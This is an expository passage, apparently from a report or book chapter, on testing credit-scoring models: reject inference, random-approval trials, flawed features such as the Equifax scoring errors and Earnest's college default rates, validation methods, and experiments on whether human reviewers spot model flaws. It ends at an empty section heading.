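Coston and colleagues worked with 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019, all from people new to the bank. It had funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. (The unfunded ones include people who turned down the bank's offer, so not all of them were rejections.)

Nobody knew whether the unfunded applicants would have repaid. The researchers therefore estimated the chances of funding and default from a fifth of the data, and used these estimates to simulate decisions and outcomes for the applicants. Models trained with extrapolation ranked all applicants by risk more accurately than models trained on funded loans alone. Testing only on funded applicants made the models without extrapolation look better than they were. It also understated how much riskier the models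 rated people from disadvantaged regions, who made up 21.7% of applications and 19.7% of funded loans.

The result shows how misleading a test on funded loans can be. But the researchers generated the artificial outcomes from the recorded features alone, which guaranteed that extrapolation's main assumption was true of those outcomes. The result is therefore not evidence that the assumption holds at the bank.

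Kozodoi and colleagues had much rarer data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random, including people it would normally have refused, and recorded the outcomes. Of these applicants, 66% fell behind on payments for at least three consecutive months, compared with 39% of the 39,579 accepted in the usual way. Most of Monedo's refusals were evidently right, but these figures imply that between a sixth and a quarter of the people it refused would have repaid, if it was accepting 20% to 40% of applicants, its historical range.

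The researchers trained models with different methods of reject inference and tested them on the random sample. The table shows the share of bad loans among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Bad loans among those ranked safest |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Count those above a score threshold as bad, the rest as good | 24.6% |
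| Group them by score and assign outcomes at an assumed rate for each group | 24.0% |
| Model the approval decision together with the outcome (the Heckman method) | 23.8% |
| Give more weight to approved loans that better represent all applicants | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1% |

Of the five established methods in the table, two did slightly better than ignoring the rejected applicants and three did worse. The researchers' own method did best. It discards the rejected applicants who look most and least like the approved ones, then fills in outcomes only where a simple model predicts them with fairly high confidence. The gain of 1.8 points is modest, though worth a significant amount of money to a large lender, and the researchers call reject inference a hard problem.

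The researchers gained more from improving the test than from improving the model. Tests on approved loans alone typically misjudged the bad rate by about 3.6 points. The researchers' alternative was off by 1.3 points. It includes rejected applicants, randomly assigns them outcomes using probabilities from an existing score, and averages the results over many draws. In a calculation with simulated loan amounts and interest rates, using this test to choose the approval rate added up to 5.7 cents of profit per dollar lent, compared with 2.1 cents from using the better model.

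Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so its decisions should have had few hidden reasons. Banks that rely on analysts can expect smaller gains than Monedo's. In the simulations, the Heckman method, which is designed for decisions that depend on hidden factors, performed better than the alternative only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the model's decisions. It did badly when overrides were few. A bank would need to know how often its staff override the model, and why, before choosing a method.

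### Approving a few applicants at random

The direct way to learn how rejected applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. Suppose the invented lender suspects that its model is wrong about the group at 20%. Using the same formula as before, with a predicted rate of 20% and a possible true rate of 10%, it needs

n = (1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.3)² / 0.1² ≈ 107 loans

If the model is right, each of these loans loses 200 on average, and the test costs about 21,400. If the true risk is 10%, the loans earn about 42,800. The lender also has an 80% chance of discovering a flaw that costs it 400,000 per 1,000 such applicants. If 1,000 such people apply each year, and the lender counts only one year of corrected lending, the test is worth running when there is at least about a 6% chance that the model is wrong in this way.

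The expense is harder to justify when the lender has no particular group in mind. Testing 50 groups this way would take 5,350 loans and cost more than a million if the model was right about all of them. The cost also rises quickly with risk, from an expected loss of 80 per loan at 18% to 1,400 at 40%. Lenders therefore have good reason to sample mostly from just above the cutoff, which leaves errors at higher predicted risks undiscovered. For example, an applicant whose risk the model puts at 60% because of a wrongly recorded debt will probably never enter the lottery.

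The choice also has to be random. If staff pick which rejected applicants get a loan, the lender learns how their favourites repay.

### The South African experiment

Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2007) describes a trial of this kind at a large South African lender. The lender offered small cash loans to working people, usually for four months at 11.75% interest a month. Senior managers thought branch staff were refusing too many applicants. Staff had reason to be cautious because their pay depended partly on how loans performed.

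The trial ran at eight branches for two months in 2004 and covered more than 3,000 new applicants. Loan officers first decided each case as usual and approved about 1,700. They then sorted the refusals into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. A computer randomly assigned the marginal applicants to approval or refusal, with a 50% chance of approval for those with better credit scores and 25% for the rest. It assigned 325 to approval and 462 to refusal.

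Officers followed the instruction to approve in only 53% of cases, so 172 marginal applicants got loans. Of these loans, 71.5% were repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the loans that officers had originally approved (p = 0.08). The lender made an estimated profit of about 32 dollars on each marginal loan, which was less than it made on ordinary loans but easily enough to satisfy its managers. At such high interest rates, a lender can break even with far more defaults than the invented lender could.

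The managers seem to have been right that staff were too strict, but the evidence is incomplete. Officers could ignore the computer, so the trial itself had a selective labels problem. It recorded repayment only for the marginal applicants officers were willing to accept, and no one knows how the other 153, who never got loans, would have repaid. The trial also couldn't show whether a looser policy would have lasted, because the lender merged into a bank holding company before applying the results.

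Karlan and Zinman also had interviewers visit applicants six to twelve months later, without telling the applicants or the survey firm about the trial. They compared everyone the computer had selected for approval with everyone it hadn't, whether or not they got a loan. Those selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and about 6 points less likely to report hunger in the household. They also scored worse on a combined measure of stress and depression, although that result was borderline (p = 0.06).

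### What a refusal does to the next application

Credit records from one and two years after the trial showed that the applicants selected for approval were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to have a credit score. Among those with a score, the two groups scored equally well. An applicant who gets no loan may therefore still lack the record that the next lender asks for, so a wrong rejection can have a lasting effect through the applicant's credit file as well as the lender's model.

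*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a lender choosing between a more and a less fair policy. Applicants from two groups return after their first decision with scores that the decision has changed. In this model, a policy that looks best on today's applicants can later turn out worse for both the lender and applicants than a fairer one.

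The invented lender earns nothing on average from a first loan to an applicant exactly at its 16.7% cutoff. Suppose borrowers who repay return for a second loan with a 12% risk of default, and those who default get no second loan. Five in six repay, and each of their second loans has an expected profit of 280, so approving the first loan adds about 233 in expected later profit. A refused applicant who returns still has a 16.7% risk, so the expected profit from lending to them is still zero. The cutoff that is right for single loans is therefore too strict when this lender can make two. The South African lender's follow-on loans were likewise more profitable than its first ones.

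Valdrighi and colleagues prove a version of this for policies that try to help the worse-off group without lowering any group's approval rate. Giving fairness enough weight benefits both sides if disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point end up in a condition that costs the lender less when they are approved than when they are refused. A policy that tries to equalise the groups may refuse more people from the better-off group, so the gain on the worse-off group must also outweigh the loss on the better-off one.

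The results depend on whether loans tend to improve borrowers' prospects, which the researchers assume to varying degrees and don't measure. They also warn against judging policies by accuracy alone. If a lender counts each refusal of an applicant who would have repaid as an error, its score can improve when applicants become worse off and riskier to lend to, because fewer of its refusals are then mistakes.

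### Objections to lending by lottery

Of 107 applicants with a true default risk of 20%, about 21 will default, and they may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record because a lender wanted data. The South African results are somewhat reassuring, since the extra loans seem to have helped on average. But an average can conceal serious harm to the minority who couldn't repay, and half of those loans were for 127 dollars or less. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) reports much more mixed effects from a similar trial with small business owners in Manila. Some evidence pointed to higher profits, apparently because businesses shed unproductive workers.

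Lenders can limit the damage by keeping trial loans small, but they then learn less, because repaying a small loan is weak evidence that a borrower would repay a large one.

Lotteries can also seem unfair, because two people with the same application can get different answers by chance. Valdrighi and colleagues note the same worry about deciding bail by the toss of a coin. The best reply is the design of the South African trial. Everyone in the draw had already been refused, so it could only add approvals, and nobody who qualified under the normal rules lost a loan. A lottery among people the lender would otherwise refuse also treats them more equally than letting a loan officer choose.

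That reply doesn't address consent. The South African applicants never learned that chance had played a part in the decision, and a borrower who knew that the lender's own staff had judged the loan too risky might have declined it. A lender could tell applicants this, but those who then accept may differ from those who decline, which would make the results less representative. Informed consent still seems more important, particularly for larger loans.

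### Making automation depend on random audits

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes making random audits a condition for automating decisions about payment fraud. It considers systems that approve low-scoring transactions, block high-scoring ones and send the rest to analysts. The company would audit a random sample of transactions and wait for the true outcomes. It could automate decisions for a range of scores only if the audited error rate, plus margins for chance and for the age of the evidence, stayed below a limit fixed in advance.

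The allowance for age is unavoidable because, as Deng proves, past audits can't guarantee anything about today's risk unless the company assumes some limit on how fast risk can change. Suppose the audits put the default rate of an approved group at no more than 13%, and the lender allows for a rise of 0.3 percentage points a month. With evidence two months old, the upper bound is 13.6%, which is below the 16.7% cutoff. With evidence 15 months old, which is quite normal for loans, it is 17.5%, and the lender may not automate.

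The method allowed automation of 67% to 84% of cases in tests with simulated audits on three sets of transaction data, assuming no change in risk over time. The evidence came late when there were too few audits, but too many took up the analysts' time that automation was supposed to save.

Applied to loan rejections, the rule would require a lender to prove that the people it automatically refuses would default more than 16.7% of the time. For a group whose true default rate is 20%, the formula requires about 1,020 random approvals, which would cost about 205,000. That is nearly ten times the cost of checking for the large flaw above, and only 1,000 such applicants apply in a year. The lender could afford this proof only for groups with default rates well above the cutoff, where it would lose more on each loan but need far fewer loans. At a true rate of 40%, it would need about 24 loans,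 at a cost of about 34,000.

Deng would send a case to a human reviewer when the evidence is insufficient. That makes sense in fraud work, because an investigator can often establish whether a payment was genuine. A loan analyst can check the applicant's documents but can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid, and if the analyst rejects the application, the outcome is again missing.

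## Flawed features: what goes wrong and why tests miss it

Lending to a random sample of refused applicants can show that a model is wrong about a group, but not why. The cause is often a single flawed feature.

### Seven kinds of flaw

The simplest flaw is wrong input data. In March 2022, Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, accidentally duplicated some debt collections in 46,400 people's files, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. At the invented lender, counting one collection twice lifts an applicant from 10% to 18%, above the cutoff.

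In a coding error, the records are right but the software computes the feature wrongly, for example by dividing a monthly income by twelve as if it were annual.

A model can also put too much weight on one feature. If a few unlucky borrowers in the training data lead it to give a collection twice the proper weight, an applicant with one collection is scored as if the record were duplicated.

Sometimes a relevant feature is missing, like the severance money that the German bank's rating system ignored.

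Other features stand in for a protected trait, such as race, that the lender is not allowed to use. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a hypothetical lender whose in-house model relies heavily on zip code, a strong proxy for race in the United States. Removing race from the data doesn't solve this, because the zip code carries much of the same information.

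Developers may train a model on information that lenders don't have when they decide on a loan. Suppose they use today's credit files instead of the files as they stood on the day of each application. Borrowers who defaulted now have a collection on file because of that default. The model learns that collections predict default almost perfectly, and it does very well in tests because the test data contain the same mistake. New applicants don't have that entry yet, so the model rates far too many of them as safe.

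Finally, the relation between a feature and default can change, as it did for credit scores in the US subprime market.

### How good averages hide a bad feature

Suppose the invented lender's software records parental-leave pay as no income. Of 10,000 applicants, 300 (3%) are on parental leave. Their true default risk is 10%, but the model predicts 20%. The table assumes the model's predictions are accurate for everyone else.

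| Applicants | True risk | Predicted risk | Expected defaults if all got loans | Predicted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4% | 4% | 160 | 160 |
| 2,700 | 10% | 10% | 270 | 270 |
| 300 on parental leave | 10% | 20% | 30 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 15% | 15% | 300 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 24% | 240 | 240 |
| All 10,000 | 10.0% | 10.3% | 1,000 | 1,030 |

Average calibration is off by only 0.3 percentage points. A lender would need the outcomes of about 80,000 loans to detect a gap that small, according to the formula used for delayed defaults.

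Lenders usually measure a model's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Here the flaw lowers the AUC from 0.683 to 0.680, only because the model now ranks the parents as riskier than the 2,000 applicants at 15%, who are actually more likely to default.

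Counting wrong decisions would reveal more. The flaw lowers the share of applicants whom the lender correctly approves or refuses from 84.8% to 82.4%. But the lender can't make this count, because it refuses all 300 parents and never sees whether they would have repaid. On the 8,700 loans it does make, the model predicts 730 defaults and about 730 occur, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though the lender forgoes 120,000 in expected profit.

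*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform had made in 2019 without human involvement. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. These gaps suggested that the platform was charging Black borrowers and men too little for their risk, and women too much.

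The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained boosted trees on the same features, without race or gender. The resulting model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Adding estimates of race and gender corrected both errors. But the AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, which is within the margin of error, so comparing the two models by AUC would have given no reason to prefer either.

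The platform's own model probably had the same flaw, since at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than White ones, and women less often than men. Coots and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but the permitted features may miss something relevant, such as whether a borrower has family who can help in a bad month. US lenders can't use the statistical correction, because the law forbids them to use race or gender in lending decisions.

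### Equifax's fixed date

Many features in a credit score depend on today's date, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated scores, and some features began to use a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date were a year old, for instance, a ten-year-old account would count as nine years old. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into the live system. Scoring models from FICO and others then ran on the wrong values, and Equifax sold the resulting scores to lenders.

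By Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people got scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. But National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) quoted an industry source who said the error left about 88% of the mortgage scores from that server unaffected and moved fewer than 1% by more than 20 points. A lender watching its average score would have seen little change.

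Equifax found the problem itself. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the company, states that Equifax began investigating on 22 March, five days after the change, and fully corrected the error on 8 April. Equifax did not have to wait for borrowers to default before investigating, because the scores themselves looked wrong.

National Mortgage Professional reported that lenders received their first notices around 20 May, six weeks after the repair, when many had already made loans using the wrong scores. Dozens of lenders and insurers later compensated customers at Equifax's expense, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* (2024). Equifax settled with both authorities without admitting wrongdoing. The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty,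 which also covered Equifax's handling of consumer disputes.

Case review would almost certainly have missed the error. Equifax (2022) stated that the information in people's credit reports had not changed, so an analyst reviewing a file would have found correct records beside a score that was somewhat too low. Nobody can tell from a report that its score should be 690 instead of 670. An analyst might have approved a few borderline applicants whose records looked better than their scores, but would have had no reason to suspect the bureau's software. A safeguard is to run the old and new code on the same files before release and compare every score.

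The duplicated collections, by contrast, appeared as two identical entries in one file, so an analyst could have noticed them, but this would have helped only applicants whose files an analyst read. On 12 April Equifax repaired the code that caused the duplicates. It kept removing them until at least November, and while doing so found 10,000 more cases dating from January 2020 onwards.

### Earnest's college default rates

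In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a US student lender (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025). The Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies and no court has tested.

Earnest refinanced student loans using a scorecard whose features and weights its staff had chosen. One feature was the Cohort Default Rate, a US government figure for how often borrowers from each college default. Two graduates with the same income, job and debts could get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid. According to the Attorney General, the feature was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, which affected approvals and loan terms.

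Earnest launched the product in 2015, used the feature until 13 September 2017, and settled almost eight years later. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest never tested its models for such disparities, and that its compliance officer never received the written certifications that company policy required for new lending criteria. Earnest also allegedly designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its refinancing decisions. A model that copies old decisions can preserve a feature's influence after the lender removes the feature.

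Earnest's underwriters reviewed individual cases, and until 2018 they could in practice override the model on approvals and prices, although written policy reserved exceptions for senior staff. But an underwriter saw one applicant at a time, with a college subscore that probably looked sensible, and someone had to compare thousands of applicants and estimate their race to see the disparity. Case review could also have made matters worse, because underwriters gave discounts for jobs they associated with high future income, such as those at top law firms, and had no established practice for recording their exceptions. A routine comparison of scores across groups could have revealed the problem before the first loan.

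A second rule was much easier to find. Until June 2023, Earnest's software automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, the US permanent residence permit. It did so before the full application, so an underwriter reviewing applications would not have seen these cases, but anyone who read the list of rules would have found this one in minutes.

Refused applicants were also poorly placed to complain. When employees declined a loan by hand, they chose the reasons from a menu that at various times lacked some of the educational features in the model. If the true reason was missing, they picked another.

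The Cohort Default Rate may have helped predict default. The French banking supervisor, the ACPR (2026), stresses in a July discussion paper that a disparity is not in itself discrimination, and that finding discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. A test can show that a feature lowers one group's scores more than another's, but someone still has to decide whether the feature's contribution to prediction justifies the difference.

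### Checking subgroups

The most direct way to find a hidden flaw is to check one group at a time. About 107 random approvals would usually be enough to reveal the error about parents on leave, but someone must first think to check that group.

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally don't record race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. One engineer said testing of credit models mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other traits too. Testing every conceivable group would produce false alarms. If a validator tests 100 groups at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, about five will appear to have a problem even when the model is sound.

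Lenders can check approval rates immediately, without waiting for defaults. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. None of the basic models used protected traits, but under one of them, a logistic regression, a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group was approved at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. Among people who would repay, the difference in approval rates, called the equal-opportunity gap, was 16.5 percentage points. This gap is stronger evidence of a flaw, because a difference in overall approval rates could reflect a real difference in risk.

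A neural network, a more complex kind of model, ranked applicants better overall, raising the AUC from 0.734 to 0.792. But it also increased the disparity, lowering the approval ratio to 0.58.

### Making risk move in a sensible direction

A validator can use a monotonicity constraint to require that predicted risk never fall as debt grows relative to income. Without such a constraint on the number of debts in collections, boosted trees may rate people with three as safer than people with two because a few borrowers with three happened to repay. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compares constrained and unconstrained models on five public credit datasets and includes a test with constraints that point the wrong way. Such a test is useful because a validator who is wrong about how a feature relates to risk can build the mistake into the model.

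The constraint controls only the direction of a feature's effect. Earnest's college feature would have passed, because a higher default rate among former students lowered an applicant's score. A model that gave a collection twice the proper weight would also pass. Equifax's fixed date would pass too, because the model would still treat older accounts as safer even though it was using the wrong ages.

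### Removing a feature and refitting

In drop-one analysis, the validator removes one feature, refits the model and checks what changes. Most practitioners Black and colleagues asked about it said this was their main way of reducing disparities. It works well when one feature carries information that no other feature has. It can also expose a feature that contains information from after the lending decision. If removing a single feature lowers the AUC from 0.95 to 0.70, there is reason to suspect that the feature contains such information.

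Removing one feature at a time and refitting the model works badly as a test when features overlap. Suppose a model uses both zip code and the applicant's nearest branch. If the validator removes the zip code, the refitted model puts more weight on the branch, and the disparity between groups hardly changes. The same happens if the validator removes only the branch, so neither feature appears to cause the disparity. Complex models can combine dozens of features to reconstruct a missing one, and several practitioners said the method is no longer enough for them.

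Lenders' internal rules are another obstacle. Many lenders bar developers from seeing data on race, to keep it out of their models, and some also withhold the test results. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it.

### Asking which features drove a prediction

Feature-attribution methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the model's average prediction and adds the applicant's features in many different orders, averaging the effect of each. If the average predicted risk is 10% and an applicant's is 18%, SHAP might attribute five of the eight extra percentage points to a debt collection and three to a short time in the job. LIME, another method, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the application and fits a simple formula to the results.

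These explanations can depend on chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to a single model, complete, and stable when the developer retrains it. In its credit example, SHAP can rank income as the most important feature in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio in the rest, even though the models differ only in their random starting point. The reason a refused applicant gets could therefore depend on which version the lender happened to use.

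Feature rankings can vary even when the model is unchanged. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports five SHAP runs on the same neural network for each of three public datasets. On a large credit dataset, the top feature stayed first in only 70% to 80% of cases, compared with 96% to 97% on the other two. Rankings also differ between methods. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which examines a credit-risk model with 17 features, the feature ranked first by LIME was ranked eleventh by SHAP.

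Feature rankings are more stable in some settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that the top three features stayed the same when numerical features were sorted into bands, though the sizes of their contributions changed substantially. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which used Taiwanese credit card data, found that rankings were stable for the strongest and weakest features but often not for those in between. A validator can use attribution to decide which features to investigate, preferably after repeating it on several retrained models, but attribution is poor evidence that a feature in the middle of the ranking is free of flaws.

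Attribution also doesn't check whether a feature's value is correct. SHAP could have correctly shown that the age of the oldest account lowered a score from Equifax's faulty server, without showing that the age was wrong.

### Searching for a fairer model

Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but approve different people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains why this matters for discrimination law. A plaintiff may defeat a lender's justification by pointing to an alternative that serves the lender equally well with less disparity. Some of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied train thousands of candidate models and, among those within 1% to 2% of the best accuracy, choose the one with the smallest disparity.

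Others accept no loss of accuracy at all. One vendor thought this inconsistent, since lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) points out that US courts and regulators have not settled what "equally effective" means, so the law offers little guidance.

When a lender chooses from thousands of models, some will look fair on the test data by luck, so the lender should check the one it picks on fresh applications. The search also reduces only the disparities it measures. For example, a lender that searches for a model with smaller gaps by race and sex may still refuse every parent on leave.

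### Simple models or complex ones with testing

With a scorecard, a validator can see that a college's default rate counts against an applicant and ask why. The lender can also state the exact reasons for a refusal without using SHAP or LIME. Earnest's settlement requires the company to have methods for ensuring that it uses interpretable models for underwriting.

But Earnest's own staff had built the scorecard containing the feature that caused its trouble. A readable model helps only if somebody reads it and recognises the flaw, and experiments have tested whether people do. Simplicity can even become a reason not to test a model. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that the lawyer's firm generally saw little value in statistical testing of logistic regressions, or even some AI models, that used ordinary credit data.

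Alcarva's results favour a complex model if the lender corrects it for bias. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model while penalising it for revealing group membership, gave an AUC of 0.765 and an approval ratio of 0.84. The uncorrected logistic regression was worse on both measures, at 0.734 and 0.67. Another method, which gives some training cases more weight, raised the ratio to 0.85 but lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. These figures come from a single lender. Some US firms also avoid methods that use protected traits in training because they fear breaking the law.

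A complex model therefore makes sense for a lender that has enough data and validators to test it regularly, provided the model's accuracy gain persists on recent loans. Without those resources, a short scorecard with routine subgroup checks seems safer. Boosted trees with few features and monotonicity constraints are a reasonable compromise. None of these choices protects against an error like Equifax's, which corrupted the features before any model used them. Every lender therefore also needs to test the software that computes its features.

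## Whether people can spot a flawed feature

Rules that require lenders to explain their decisions rest partly on the assumption that people who can see how a model reached its result will notice when its reasoning is wrong. Explanations have other uses, such as telling a refused applicant what to change, but human oversight depends on this assumption because a reviewer has to know when to disagree with the model.

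Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested the assumption for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in the UK. They chose three of the flaws from the previous section: wrong input data, too much weight on one feature, and a missing relevant feature.

### The FCA experiment

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes how researchers trained a small decision tree on real credit files to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment within 12 months. They then wrote five credit card applications based on the tree.

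| Decision | The applicant | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | No debt collections, income of £40,000 | Nothing |
| Rejected | Four collections, 96% of credit limit in use, income of £21,117 | Nothing |
| Rejected | Same as the accepted applicant, but the algorithm had one collection on record | Wrong input data |
| Rejected | One real collection, 11% of limit in use, income of £180,000 | Overreliance on the collection |
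| Rejected | One late payment, 80% of limit in use, income of £280,000 | Income ignored |

The 8,860 participants, all UK adults, each judged the five applications online in random order. For each one, they imagined being the applicant, read a profile they were to treat as true, and read a message from the lender. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

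The lender's message explained the decision in one of four ways, which the researchers assigned at random:

- The data list, which served as the comparison, showed all the information available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants. It didn't say which items had counted.
- The feature explanation showed only the features the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application.
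- The combined explanation added sources and averages to the feature explanation.
- The last version also gave the exact decision rule, such as rejecting anyone with more than 0.5 debt collections in the past 24 months.

The table shows how many people judged each application correctly.

| Application | Data list | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
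| Correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong input data | 92% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Overreliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Missing relevant feature | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Explaining the algorithm's reasoning made the wrong entry slightly easier to catch, but it made both flaws in the reasoning harder to catch. The exact rule hurt detection the most, lowering it by 12 percentage points for overreliance and 5 points for the missing feature compared with the same explanation without the rule.

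Participants in the other groups still felt better informed than those with the data list. In the data-list group, 62% thought they had enough information, and the share was 12 to 16 points higher in the other groups. The share who felt confident about challenging a decision was 72% with the data list and 76% to 78% in the other groups. But the question was about how confident they would feel disagreeing with a decision *if they thought it was wrong*, so they could be right to feel confident and still fail to notice that anything was wrong.

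Many people who challenged a decision misidentified the problem. Among those with the data list who challenged the fifth application, 61% said the algorithm had ignored something important. So about 31% of the whole group both challenged the decision and gave the right reason. Among those with the decision rule, about 14% did. This matters for appeals, since the lender in the experiment said it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason.

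For overreliance, 19% of challengers in the comparison group picked the intended reason. This low figure means little because most of the others said that the algorithm had ignored relevant information, which is also true of an algorithm that looks only at debt collections.

### Why more explanation could make people worse

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that an error is easier to notice in a shorter list. The data list had six rows, while the feature explanation for the application with the false debt collection had only one. This fits the small improvement on that application, but it can't explain why people with shorter explanations did worse on the other two flaws.

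The second hypothesis is that people who can see the algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. For example, if the rule rejects anyone with a collection and an applicant has one, the rejection looks correct. Adding the rule to the message did harm even though nothing else in the message changed, which supports this hypothesis.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) found in *Expl(AI)ned* that people shown feature explanations changed how much weight they gave each piece of information to match the explanation. Participants also revised their beliefs unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, the same researchers describe an investment game that mimics lending, in which an investor risks 10 units and gets back 20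 or nothing, depending on whether the borrower repays. A loan officer who reweighted information to match a model's explanations would gradually become a less independent check on the model.

The data list may also have done well partly because it simply drew attention to the decisive fact. It showed the fifth applicant's income of £280,000 next to an average of £43,166. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it. Participants could still find it in the profile, but they had to compare the profile with the explanation to notice that it was missing. This difference can't account for the further harm from the decision rule, and the experiment did not test any of these causes directly.

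### How far the FCA result applies to loan officers

The participants were members of the public, and the algorithm was much simpler than most lenders' models. Working loan officers may do better. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which officers made more accurate decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically.

A larger problem is that there were no real repayments or defaults to check decisions against. A decision was "incorrect" if it disagreed with the researchers' own predictions, some of which are debatable. The fifth applicant, for example, reported earning £280,000 but had a late payment and was using 80% of a £2,000 credit limit, which might make an experienced analyst suspicious. Participants had to assume the income figure was true, while an analyst would ask for proof.

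The experiment also had only one application for each flaw, so the effect of the type of flaw can't be separated from the effect of the particular application. Participants who challenged every refusal of a high earner would have got both reasoning flaws right without understanding either. The only correct rejection was an easy case, an applicant with four debt collections and a low income, so the experiment hardly tested whether people would challenge decisions they should have accepted.

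Three of the five decisions were wrong, presumably a far higher share than at a working lender. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because its model ignores a relevant feature. If reviewers performed like the comparison group, they would catch about 26 of the 50. They would also fail to accept 6% of the 950 correct refusals, or 57 cases. Even if some of the 57 were "don't know" answers, a large share of the reviewers' objections would be mistaken.

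The absolute percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many flaws a bank's staff would catch. The comparison between explanations is stronger evidence, because more than 2,000 people were randomly assigned to each version.

### Apartment prices and a visible formula

Earlier experiments found the same danger outside lending. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, but the researchers chose the apartments and models so that everyone got the same predictions, with one exception.

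The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This worked for ordinary apartments, but it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at an absurd $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's prices, but people who saw either formula stayed closer to the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price.

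In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more than unwarned participants did, and those who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than those who didn't. Among unwarned participants, those who saw the formula still did worse.

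Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange layout. The warning's success fits this account. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula, and two features seem unlikely to overload anyone. The FCA researchers' second hypothesis may fit better. People who can follow the arithmetic may check it instead of asking whether a third bathroom is worth another $350,000.

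Models were still useful on ordinary apartments, where participants with a model made better estimates than those without one and would have done even better by copying its predictions. It is hard for a reviewer to know which cases are unusual enough to justify departing from the model.

### Adding expert knowledge

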